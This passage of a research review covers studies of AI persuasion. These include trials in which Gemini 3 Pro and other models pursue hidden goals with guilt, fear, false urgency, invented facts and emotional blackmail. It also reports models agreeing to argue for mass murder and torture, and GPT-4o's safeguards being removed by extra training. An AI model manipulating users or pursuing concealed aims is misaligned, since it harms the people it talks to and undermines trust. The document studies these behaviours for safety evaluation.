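For example, suppose 40% of the conversations are complete and the model has averaged 61 words instead of the intended 51. The target for the remaining conversations is (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words, which would bring the average over the whole study to 51.

The constraint reduced AI's effect by 4.2 points and removed its lead over the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversation length can't explain the drop, because participants exchanged about as many turns with the constrained AI (6.4) as with the unconstrained one (6.5).

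AI's advantage over the best human persuaders therefore depended on writing more text in the same time. But writing more doesn't explain why the AI, when limited to the experts' speed and length, was still about as persuasive as debaters who had spent 16 hours on paid research and another eight on coaching. Its effect was also several points larger than that of random laypeople.

The constraint shortened the AI's messages, but it also made participants wait longer for each one, and they rated the constrained AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human. Researchers could separate these influences by testing long messages that arrive after a delay and short messages that arrive immediately.

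### Counting checkable claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it provides. An automated system like the one in the 2025 trials counted and checked the factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unconstrained and about 12 when constrained. The constraint also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Their ratings of how well the persuader understood them fell by only 6.8 points.

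On a logarithmic scale, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect on opinions across 13 human and AI conditions in the first two studies.

Here too, the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, so the correlation doesn't prove that the claims changed people's minds. Conditions with more claims usually also had longer messages, which have more room for examples, answers to objections and polite acknowledgements. Averaging also removes the differences between individual conversations, so a correlation can look much stronger across 13 group averages than across thousands of people.

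The debaters' results suggest that the number of claims isn't the full explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the debaters. It should have been more persuasive if people respond mainly to the number of claims.

A rough calculation also suggests that the constraint probably removed something useful besides claims. In the first study, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points with about 3 claims, and AI moved them by 12.9 points with about 37. If every doubling of the number of claims has the same effect, each adds about 1.3 points. Cutting AI from 37 claims to 12 should then have reduced its effect by about 2 points, but the constraint reduced it by 4.2. Two groups are too few, though, to establish the exact relationship between the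 number of claims and persuasion.

The researchers also compared people and AI after adjusting for the number of claims in each conversation. Excluding the constrained AI, people were 0.9 points less persuasive than AI (interval −3.0 to 1.1). Including it, people were 1.4 points more persuasive (interval −0.1 to 3.0). Neither difference is statistically significant, which fits the view that information explains much of AI's lead. But this adjustment can mislead, because participants influence how many claims they receive. A curious person may ask more questions and hear more facts, and may also be more willing to reconsider.

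A direct test would use the same model, message length and delay throughout, and randomly assign the model to make 5, 12 or 25 claims. If persuasion rose with the number of claims, the explanation would be much stronger.

### Does more information mean better reasoning?

The accuracy of the claims made little difference to how persuasive they were. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. If participants had been weighing the evidence and rejecting false claims, the less accurate persuaders should have done worse, so it is hard to attribute AI's lead to good reasoning.

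Rational persuasion requires people to weigh the evidence, and participants had little chance to do so. They received 37 claims in 14 minutes, which left about 23 seconds for each, including the time they spent writing replies. Someone who receives several screens of figures about pension costs, rather than a few claims they can question one by one, may simply conclude that there is a lot of evidence. The participants' ratings of argument strength don't show whether they were persuaded rationally, because they were rating how strong the arguments seemed and mostly couldn't check them.

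The result isn't evidence of manipulation either. The models had instructions to inform people, and a model that supplied only true and relevant facts could have scored the same as one that made many errors. The contests most clearly reward quickly producing many plausible and relevant claims, which depends on broad knowledge and fluent writing.

### Raising real money

Participants can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, the only AI persuader, was prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve.

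In the paper's June version, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The difference was 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to AI, and those who gave also gave more.

AI was reported to be nearly three times as effective as the canvassers in the June version and more than three times as effective in the revised version. Both ratios are much less certain than the difference in pence, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from zero to 12.8 pence. If AI's effect is held at 17.2 pence, AI would be about 1.3 times as effective at the top of that interval, and the ratio would be very large near the bottom.

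Participants rated AI higher than the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including making a plan to act and anticipating regret. The prompt had mentioned only one of the seven. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is better across a broad range of methods. However, the ratings may partly reflect a general good impression, because people who enjoy a conversation may rate their partner highly on everything.

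The text chat may also have made the canvassers' usual skills less useful. They normally work face to face, where they can use their voice and appearance and see when someone is losing interest. The experiment shows that AI is better than these canvassers at fundraising by text, but it doesn't show which would raise more on a doorstep.

The explanation based on claims may not apply to donations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, even though such conversations are good at changing opinions. A model's ranking on opinion change may therefore be a poor guide to how well it gets people to act.

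### Most of the effect fades within months

Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. Its lead over the human debaters must have shrunk too, from 4.6 points to about 0.7 if the debaters' effect faded at the same rate.

In the 2025 trials, 36–42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would be left after five months. The 15% found here suggests that most of the loss comes early and that a small part lasts much longer. This comparison is rough because the two sets of trials used different issues and models.

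Whether it matters that the effect fades depends on the persuader's purpose. A government trying to build lasting support for a higher pension age would gain little from a single conversation. A fundraiser needs the effect to last only until the donor has paid, and a campaign could hold its conversations in the week before a vote. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day could also hear the argument many times, which none of these experiments tested.

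### Influence outside the laboratory

Critics accept that AI won these contests but doubt that the results show much about its influence elsewhere. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, Linch calls the set-ups quite contrived. Linch estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional, mainly because its visible effects on the world seem small. Linch also argues that the paper overstates the donation result, since the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound.

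Part of this disagreement comes from how each side defines persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, attracting attention and shaping what whole groups believe, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues claim only that AI is better in text conversation, so both could be right. The lack of visible effects is also weak evidence about AI's ability, because few organisations may have tried to use it this way, and successful influence can be hard to notice.

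Laboratory tests might underestimate what models can do. Linch points to researchers in Zurich who secretly posted AI-written replies on ChangeMyView, the forum OpenAI used for its writing test. According to Linch, the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, while OpenAI's graders had put GPT-4o at about the 78th. The two figures measure different things, since OpenAI's graders rated how persuasive the replies seemed, not whether they changed anyone's mind. The covert accounts also lied about who they were, which no ethical trial would allow, and people who post on ChangeMyView have already asked to hear opposing views.

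In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues that getting people to listen is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI would cost $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a better argument doesn't reduce.

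Suppose 1% of the people a campaign contacts have a full conversation with an AI that moves their opinions by 12.9 points. The average shift across everyone contacted is then 0.13 points. If human canvassers get 5% to talk and move them by 6.9 points, the average is 0.35 points. The canvassers are less persuasive per conversation but have more than twice the overall effect because more people talk to them. The 1% and 5% participation rates are invented, and the experiments can't supply real ones because they paid everyone to take part.

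Hackenburg and colleagues agree with much of this. They again acknowledge that long conversations are difficult to reproduce outside a paid study, and add that the number of people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. They also note that results may differ when larger sums, votes or health decisions are at stake instead of a £1 bonus.

They answer the objection about text by pointing out that much political persuasion already happens in writing. Campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and parties in India and Brazil rely heavily on WhatsApp. Some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and in those conversations the AI already has their attention. People may not discount arguments they know came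 from AI, since labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in an earlier study.

These replies show that the setting is realistic, but not how large the effect would be there. Someone who asks a chatbot about pensions hasn't agreed to a debate and can close the window at any time. The chatbot may also replace a newspaper article or a conversation with a friend that would have been just as persuasive. To measure the difference AI makes, a field trial would have to randomly assign voters or donors to receive an AI's messages, a human canvasser's messages or neither. It would also need to count everyone contacted, including those who never replied.

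## How often models manipulate and whether it works

A 2026 Google DeepMind trial of Gemini 3 Pro measured both how often the model used guilt, fear or other manipulative tactics and how far it moved people. The contests with debaters and canvassers measured only the second. On public policy, the model used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not told to, but it changed people's minds at similar rates either way. Two tests with simulated users compare more models and show no common trend across generations. Recent Gemini models did badly in both, while recent GPT and Claude models did well.

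### Two versions of Gemini and a set of cards

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant rated a view or preference from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again.

About a third of participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had a hidden goal but no instructions to use the tactics, and that was told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The rest read six one-sided cards instead, so the trial compares a persuasive chat with persuasive reading rather than with neutral information.

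The policy questions were real, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, people divided an imaginary $1,000, £1,000 or ₹100,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between a stronger supplement and a safer one. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds and the supplements, and told participants so at the end.

The trial measured changes in belief in two ways. People who began on the side opposite the model's counted as flipping if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who began neutral or on the model's side counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80 when the end was 100.

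Two further measures recorded what participants did. The first was whether they signed a petition or asked to speak to an adviser, which cost them nothing. The second was whether they gave up or risked real money. In the policy experiments, they could donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could stake a smaller bonus on their investment plan, and in the health experiments, they could trade part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

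### Counting the tactics

The researchers counted eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common. A judge model marked each reply that contained at least one of the eight.

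The judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled, but on a harder set it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard cases agreed with the judge slightly more than with the raters. Both levels of agreement were close to chance, so it seems that nobody can reliably say where a strong appeal becomes manipulative.

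Such errors distort low rates more than high ones. Suppose the judge catches 94% of real tactics but also flags 3% of innocent replies. A measured rate of 30.3% would then mean a true rate of about 30%, while a measured 8.8% would mean only about 6.4%. Akbulut and colleagues checked the judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't count tactics in finance or health.

They also ran policy conversations with simulated participants. The model used a manipulative tactic in 64.5% of replies when instructed to manipulate and in 22.3% when given only a hidden goal, more than twice the rates with people. When it was only helping the simulated participant to decide, the rate was 1.9%. Having a goal therefore seems to be enough to produce some manipulation. The higher rates with simulated participants also suggest that tests with simulated users overstate how often a model would manipulate real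 ones.

### More tactics, similar results

The table shows odds ratios relative to the people who read cards, where 1 means no difference. Each cell gives the ratio for the version with instructions to manipulate, then the ratio for the version with only a hidden goal. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
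| Strengthened view | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Flipped view | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Petition or adviser | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In public policy, both versions beat the cards on three of the four outcomes, and the two versions did not differ significantly on any of them. Among people who began on the other side, about 49% switched sides after talking to the version instructed to manipulate, 46% after talking to the other version, and 31% after reading cards.

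Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative tactics doesn't necessarily make a model more successful. That is a fair reading, but the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The 95% interval for the gap between 49% and 46% runs from slightly below zero to about 10 points, and 10 points would be a large part of the AI's advantage over the cards. The difference in how often the two versions used tactics was also fairly small. At the measured rates, five replies from the version instructed to manipulate would include about 1.5 with a tactic, compared with 0.4 from the other version.

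The other two subjects give some reason to think the instruction helped. In finance, it significantly raised the share of people who strengthened their view, and in health it raised both belief outcomes. In all twelve cells of the table, the version with the instruction did at least as well as the version without it. The twelve results aren't independent, because the same people supplied several of them, but the pattern fits a small benefit better than no benefit.

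The researchers also examined which tactics were associated with changes in people's views and actions. People were less likely to change their views when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or attacked their trust in their sources. No tactic was significantly associated with actions. But the researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random. A model may appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

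Participants don't seem to have noticed much. Asked to rate how balanced the model was on policy on a five-point scale, they gave the version told to manipulate 3.5 and the other version 3.7.

### Strong results in finance and weak ones in health

The AI's odds ratio for strengthening people's views was 4.76 in finance but 1.04 in health, mostly because the cards it was compared with were much less effective in finance. The cards strengthened the views of 17% of eligible people in finance and 58% in health. Gemini, when instructed to manipulate, did so for 49% in finance and 59% in health.

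Flips are better evidence of a real difference between the subjects. The same version of Gemini flipped 65% of people in finance and 55% in health, compared with 35% and 46% for the cards. The stronger health cards still account for part of the gap in the odds ratios. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people found the health cards persuasive because they were written as reviews from other users, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions.

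In health, the version with only a hidden goal strengthened the views of 50% of people, 8 percentage points fewer than the cards did. The researchers think Gemini's safeguards on medical topics may have kept it close to the information in its instructions, making the conversation dull. Participants rated it 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 4.3 in public policy, and found it more repetitive.

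The instruction to manipulate raised the knowledge rating in health to 3.3, so the version with that instruction may have done better than the other because it was more engaging, rather than because guilt and fear worked.

Using invented products also limits how far the results apply to real decisions. Nobody could have prior knowledge of a supplement that doesn't exist, whereas someone choosing a real pension fund could look up its fees or ask a relative. Neither option was clearly wrong, so a person who followed the model's advice hadn't necessarily made a bad decision.

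### Differences between countries

Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to take an action or commit money, but fewer of them strengthened their views.

These figures combine all three groups, including the people who read cards, so they show that Indian participants responded differently to the experiment as a whole, not that AI has a larger effect in India. The policies and funds also differed between countries. Still, testing a model only on British or American volunteers would provide little basis for predicting the results in India.

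### The missing honest group

None of the groups talked to a model limited to honest argument. The version with just a hidden goal came closest, because the researchers had told it not to deceive. But it could still play on fear or guilt, and did in some replies. The trial therefore shows what an instruction to manipulate adds to a model that already manipulates a little, but not how much of the AI's advantage over the cards would remain if all its arguments were honest.

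The conversation itself may account for much of that advantage, since cards can't answer questions. Researchers could separate its effect from that of manipulation by adding a group whose model is allowed to give only accurate facts and reasons, with people checking a sample of its replies. If that model also flipped 46% of opponents, manipulation would have contributed little.

The trial also tested only one model, so it cannot show whether results change between generations. King reports that DeepMind has released the materials needed to run the same kind of trial, so others could repeat it with later models.

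### Asking models to argue for terrible things

A much cheaper test measures only whether a model will try to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval, developed by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. A persuasion attempt is any content with the apparent goal of changing or reinforcing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. This definition includes honest arguments for good causes as well as lies for bad ones.

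The test has 600 topics in six categories of 100. Two categories are harmless, one covering facts and the other opinions. The other four cover controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and extreme harm such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking. The tested model receives instructions to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who strongly disagrees at first. Another copy of GPT-4o judges whether each reply is an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model identifies refusals.

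Kowal and colleagues describe the result as a model's propensity to persuade. But the model has received an order, so the test measures willingness.

In 2025, every model tested attempted persuasion on all the harmless topics. On topics involving extreme harm, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always refused. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it in about 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in more than half.

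GPT-4o's safeguards depended on how the researchers phrased the request. It refused every time they asked for direct help with the acts in the 100 extreme topics. But when they told it to persuade someone else to commit the same acts, it tried in 59 cases. Apparently, its training to refuse help with crimes did not extend to recommending them.

Someone who can train a model further can remove even these limits. After the researchers gave GPT-4o a small amount of extra training to defeat its safeguards, it attempted persuasion on 93% to 100% of topics in each kind of extreme harm.

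It is easier to judge whether a reply attempts to persuade than whether it is manipulative. The judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages, but on only 77% for extreme topics. Four other judge models gave GPT-4o similar scores on the extreme topics, and the five judges' estimates of its attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65% when GPT-4o also played the user. But the judge did no better than chance when the researchers asked it to grade the strength of persuasion on a 100-level scale, so the attempt rate counts a half-hearted argument the same as a determined one.

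### GPT and Claude try less, Gemini more

FAR.AI repeated the test on newer models and reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on the extreme topics (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*). Both also refused 15–20% of requests about conspiracy theories and weakening human control. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all the extreme requests, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

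Whether compliance has risen or fallen depends partly on which older model is used for comparison. GPT-5.1 is much more cautious than GPT-4o, but o3 and o4-mini already refused nearly everything in 2025. The compliance rate of Google's Gemini Pro rose and fell from one release to the next over the year, with no overall trend. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than Gemini 3 Pro, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash had complied almost every time.

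The rate of attempted persuasion can also depend on the reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of extreme topics at the low setting, but on only about 25% at the high setting. At the high setting, it would look more cautious than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attempted persuasion on 35%. The reasoning setting made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

The wording of the prompt had a smaller effect. The original prompt described the exchange as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75% of the extreme topics.

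These results come from a different kind of test than DeepMind's trial. King explains that the trial tested the general ability to manipulate, and that Google separately tests its safeguards on subjects such as terrorism. A model that refuses every extreme request could still pressure people about their savings.

### Did Gemini also become more effective?

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model manipulated people more effectively than non-AI material did, but not significantly more effectively than earlier models. Its results were below the level at which Google would investigate further.

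Kowal and colleagues dispute how reassuring this is. They point out that Google's own chart shows the odds of flipping someone's view more than doubling from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. The margins of error cover almost the whole chart, so a real increase could easily have failed to reach significance. They think the newer model most likely manipulates both more readily and more effectively.

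The estimate is weak evidence of an increase because its margin of error is so wide that a large rise could appear by chance. The data also don't show that the two models are equal.

Settling whether newer models change more minds would take a much larger trial. Suppose an older model persuades 46% of opponents to switch sides and a newer one persuades 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,100 opponents for each model. In DeepMind's policy experiments, just over 40% of participants started as opponents, so each model would need roughly 2,500 participants in a single subject. The 2026 trial had about 1,200 for each version of Gemini in public policy.

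### Hidden goals and vulnerable users

The Attempt to Persuade Eval instructs models to persuade but doesn't check which tactics they use. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines the tactics of 13 models, the oldest from 2023, in 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, unclear rules, public issues, shopping and life choices. In each four-turn conversation, the model had a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, but could choose its own approach. It wrote private thoughts before each reply.

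GPT-4o played the user. Another copy of GPT-4o then read the replies and private thoughts of the model being tested and scored it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150. The strategies included false urgency, invented facts and emotional blackmail.

Four models averaged more than 30: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each scored significantly higher than all nine other models. They were also among the five most capable models, as rated on Chatbot Arena. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had the second-highest Arena rating but scored significantly lower than the other four. Yue and colleagues infer that greater general ability may raise the risk of manipulation, but that post-training can prevent this.

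The exception shows that a more capable model needn't score higher. The rest of the pattern is less certain. Yue and colleagues set the threshold for high ability at an Arena rating of 1420, which DeepSeek-V3.2 passed by only 4 points. Chatbot Arena voters may also prefer replies that flatter them, and flattery is one of the 15 strategies, so it could raise both a model's Arena rating and its manipulation score.

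Comparing models from the same developer gives results similar to FAR.AI's. The high-scoring group included Qwen3.6-Plus but not the older Qwen2.5-VL, and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the Gemini comparison is between a large model and a small one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were in the lower-scoring group, as were their predecessors.

### What a CogManip score includes

Part of every score comes from the model following its instructions. The prompt forbids the model to mention its hidden goal, so a model that simply obeyed would score points for two of the three most common strategies: posing as neutral while steering the user, and appearing to share the user's aims while pursuing others.

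The researchers also told the judge not to give a zero lightly and to find as many strategies as possible. A total of 30 averages 2 out of 10 per strategy, which the scoring guide classes as weak, although the points weren't spread evenly across strategies. When people scored a sample of the same conversations, their scores correlated only 0.46 with the judge's, even after the researchers adjusted for how harsh each person was.

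GPT-5.4 may have scored lower because it wrote less about its plans. The judge looked for strategies that a model had planned in its private thoughts, and GPT-5.4 wrote the shortest thoughts of the 13 models, about half as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Length can't be the main explanation for the differences between models, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest thoughts and wasn't in the high-scoring group either. Researchers could check for an effect of length by having the judge score only the replies.

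Yue and colleagues also report that simulated users resisted less when models manipulated more, with a correlation of −0.89. This seems to contradict the DeepMind trial, in which using more tactics brought no significant gain on public policy. The DeepMind result is better evidence about people, because real participants reported their own views. The simulated users in Yue and colleagues' study were instructed to waver 30–60% of the time when the model touched on a weakness. The same judge also scored manipulation and resistance in a single reading, so a conversation it rated as manipulative could easily get a low resistance score as well.

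CogManip's experiment with different prompts may be its most useful part for comparing models. Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 either to be objective and respect the user's independence, or to push harder for a particular outcome. Under the first prompt, DeepSeek's score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.4 points and its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.0. Under the second, they rose by 0.7 and 0.4. The simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed under either prompt. A company that deploys DeepSeek-V3.2 could therefore make it noticeably more or less manipulative by changing a few sentences, so a single score is a poor guide to how it would treat customers.

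## Nine persuasion tests on the same fifteen models

A model's manipulation score can depend on the prompt, and its ranking can also depend on the test. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, released between 2023 and 2026, and found that the rankings agreed only weakly. Among five leading models, they didn't agree at all. This is partly because most of the tests favour models with high general capability, while some of the most capable models decline to manipulate, which lowers their scores on tests that prompt them to do so.

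### The tests

All nine tests come from earlier studies, including OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. GPT-4.1-mini plays the target in the seven tests that need one, and GPT-4o judges the three that need a judge. Neither is among the fifteen models. Every model receives the same items.

| Test | The tested model's task | Score | Needs manipulation? | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | Change in the target's rating | No | 0.98 |
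| Reduce Meat | Talk the target into eating less meat | Change in the target's stated intention | No | 0.82 |
| Benign Request | Get a resistant target to agree to something harmless | Judge's rating | No | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Win rate against a GPT-4 text, according to the judge | No | 0.97 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | Rating by a scoring model trained on human choices | No | 0.99 |
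| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | How often the target gives that answer | Yes | 0.98 |
| MakeMePay | Con the target out of up to $100 | Average payment | Yes | 0.97 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the target to say a secret word | Games won | Yes | 0.97 |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Change in how many others choose it | Yes | 0.74 |

Dementaviciute and colleagues call the five tests that don't need manipulation "rational persuasion". The label describes only the goal, because a model can still use guilt or invented evidence to reach a harmless goal. The prompt for Benign Request lists 15 manipulative strategies that the model may use.

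The study compares tests rather than generations of models. It includes only one Claude model and two from OpenAI, and models from the same developer usually differ greatly in size. The results apply only to adapted versions of the published tests.

### How far the rankings agree

The researchers first checked that each test ranked the models consistently, because a test whose ranking changes each time can't agree with any other test. They split each test's items into two random halves and measured the correlation, r, between the two halves' results. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so they corrected for length by estimating the full test's reliability as 2r/(1 + r). For example, Reduce Meat's reliability of 0.82 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70 between halves.

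Only Mislead Debate fell below the conventional minimum of 0.80, so the researchers left it out of most of the analysis. The 28 pairs formed by the other eight tests had a mean rank correlation of 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.50, and the highest for any pair was 0.73. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reported a mean correlation of about 0.68 between tests of general capability, using an older set of models.

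Noise explains little of the disagreement. Two tests with reliabilities r₁ and r₂ can't be expected to correlate more than √(r₁r₂), even if they measure the same thing. For the two least reliable of the eight, Reduce Meat and Benign Request, this ceiling is √(0.82 × 0.90), or 0.86. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling, which estimates the correlation without noise, raised the mean only from 0.25 to 0.29.

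Replacing the judge or the target also made fairly little difference. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the rankings for Rationale and MakeMeSay correlated at 0.97 or higher with the originals, though the correlation for Benign Request was lower, at 0.73. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target, the rankings for two tests correlated at 0.77 and 0.83 with the originals. GPT-4o agreed with human verdicts on Rationale 77% of the time, but there were no human verdicts for the other tests. None of the tests involved persuading a real person.

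A reliable ranking can still depend on an arbitrary choice. Reduce Meat's target has two personalities, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the models' rankings on the two were somewhat opposed (correlation −0.30). Dementaviciute and colleagues limited messages in Mislead Debate to 512 tokens, which was stricter than the test's original limits. When they removed the limit, the test's reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the ranking under the 512-token limit. Removing the limit therefore changed the ranking about as much as switching to another test would.

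Most of the agreement between the tests came from the weaker models. The mean correlation was 0.35 among the ten models the researchers ran on their own computers, which include the smallest ones. It was 0.00 (interval −0.16 to 0.19) among the five they reached through online services, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The smallest models ranked near the bottom on most tests, but the order of the models above them was not consistent across tests.

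We would expect some of this drop even if the tests measured a common skill, because closely matched models are harder to rank consistently. But regulators and developers mainly need to compare leading models with their immediate successors, and for these, the choice of test may largely determine which model appears more persuasive.

### Removing general capability

To measure general capability, the researchers gave every model 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 541 prompts from IFEval, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions. They put the two results on a common scale and averaged them. The table shows how closely each persuasion ranking followed this capability score.

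| Test | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | −0.04 |
| False Claim | −0.57 |

With fifteen models, a random ranking would usually give a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52, so the results for Benign Request and MakeMePay could be chance. Subjective Opinion has the strongest correlation with the capability score. Its ranking is closer to that score than to any other persuasion ranking, so a researcher could have predicted most of it from the score's two tests, which don't involve persuasion.

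Two persuasion tests may therefore agree only because both favour capable models. Partial correlation estimates how well they would agree if all the models were equally capable. For tests X and Y and capability C, it is

ρ(XY without C) = (ρ(XY) − ρ(XC) × ρ(YC)) / √((1 − ρ(XC)²) × (1 − ρ(YC)²))

The numerator subtracts the correlation we would expect from capability alone, and the denominator adjusts for how much of each ranking capability doesn't explain. For example, Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat have a correlation of 0.56. Their correlations with capability are 0.90 and 0.63, which multiply to 0.57, so capability accounts for all of their agreement and the partial correlation is about zero.

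Controlling for capability can also reveal agreement between tests. False Claim and Reduce Meat have a correlation of −0.11. Capability is linked to a low score on one and a high score on the other, so on its own it would produce a correlation of −0.57 × 0.63, or −0.36. The actual correlation is higher, so the partial correlation is positive, at 0.39.

Over all 28 pairs, removing capability lowered the mean from 0.25 to 0.15. Removing any ranking, even a meaningless one, shifts these figures a little, so Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated the calculation with 2,000 random orderings of the models in place of capability. A drop as large as the one for capability would be rare by chance (p = 0.01).

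Subjective Opinion may still measure persuasion. Greater knowledge and better reasoning may make a model better at changing the target's mind, and the calculation removes that advantage too. It removes only what MMLU-Pro and IFEval measure, so a skill such as reading other people would remain.

### Refusals that look like failures

False Claim correlates negatively with model capability because more capable models decline the task more often, not because weaker models are better at misleading the target.

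In False Claim, a model receives a question and a false answer, and must write a paragraph of misleading evidence. For example, it might argue that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by citing an invented authority. There are 120 questions and eleven strategies, so each model writes 1,320 paragraphs. GPT-4.1-mini reads each paragraph and answers the question.

GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it argued as asked, the target gave the false answer 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. If its corrections never misled the target, its overall score would be 36% of 91%, or about 33%. A model that declined only 12% of the time, as EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did, and had the median success rate would score about 55%.

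Claude Fable 5.1 declined most often, in 84% of cases. Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs declined rose with capability (correlation 0.76), and the score fell as that share rose (−0.81). When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, more capable models tended to rank higher rather than lower. False Claim's mean correlation with the other seven tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. That change alone would raise the mean correlation among all eight tests from 0.25 to about 0.41.

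Direct refusals had a smaller effect. The main analysis scores them as zero, and leaving them out raised the mean from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that increase came from leaving out Claude Fable 5.1's results on MakeMeSay, where it refused every game. Most of the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every time. The researchers didn't look for indirect refusals on the other tests, so willingness may affect the rankings more than these figures show.

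Suppose an older model complies with 95 of 100 requests to mislead someone and succeeds in 40% of those attempts, while its successor complies with only 30 but succeeds in 90%. The overall score falls from 38 to 27, even though the success rate per attempt more than doubles.

The successor is safer as released, but the success rate per attempt matters more if someone removes its safeguards, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o.

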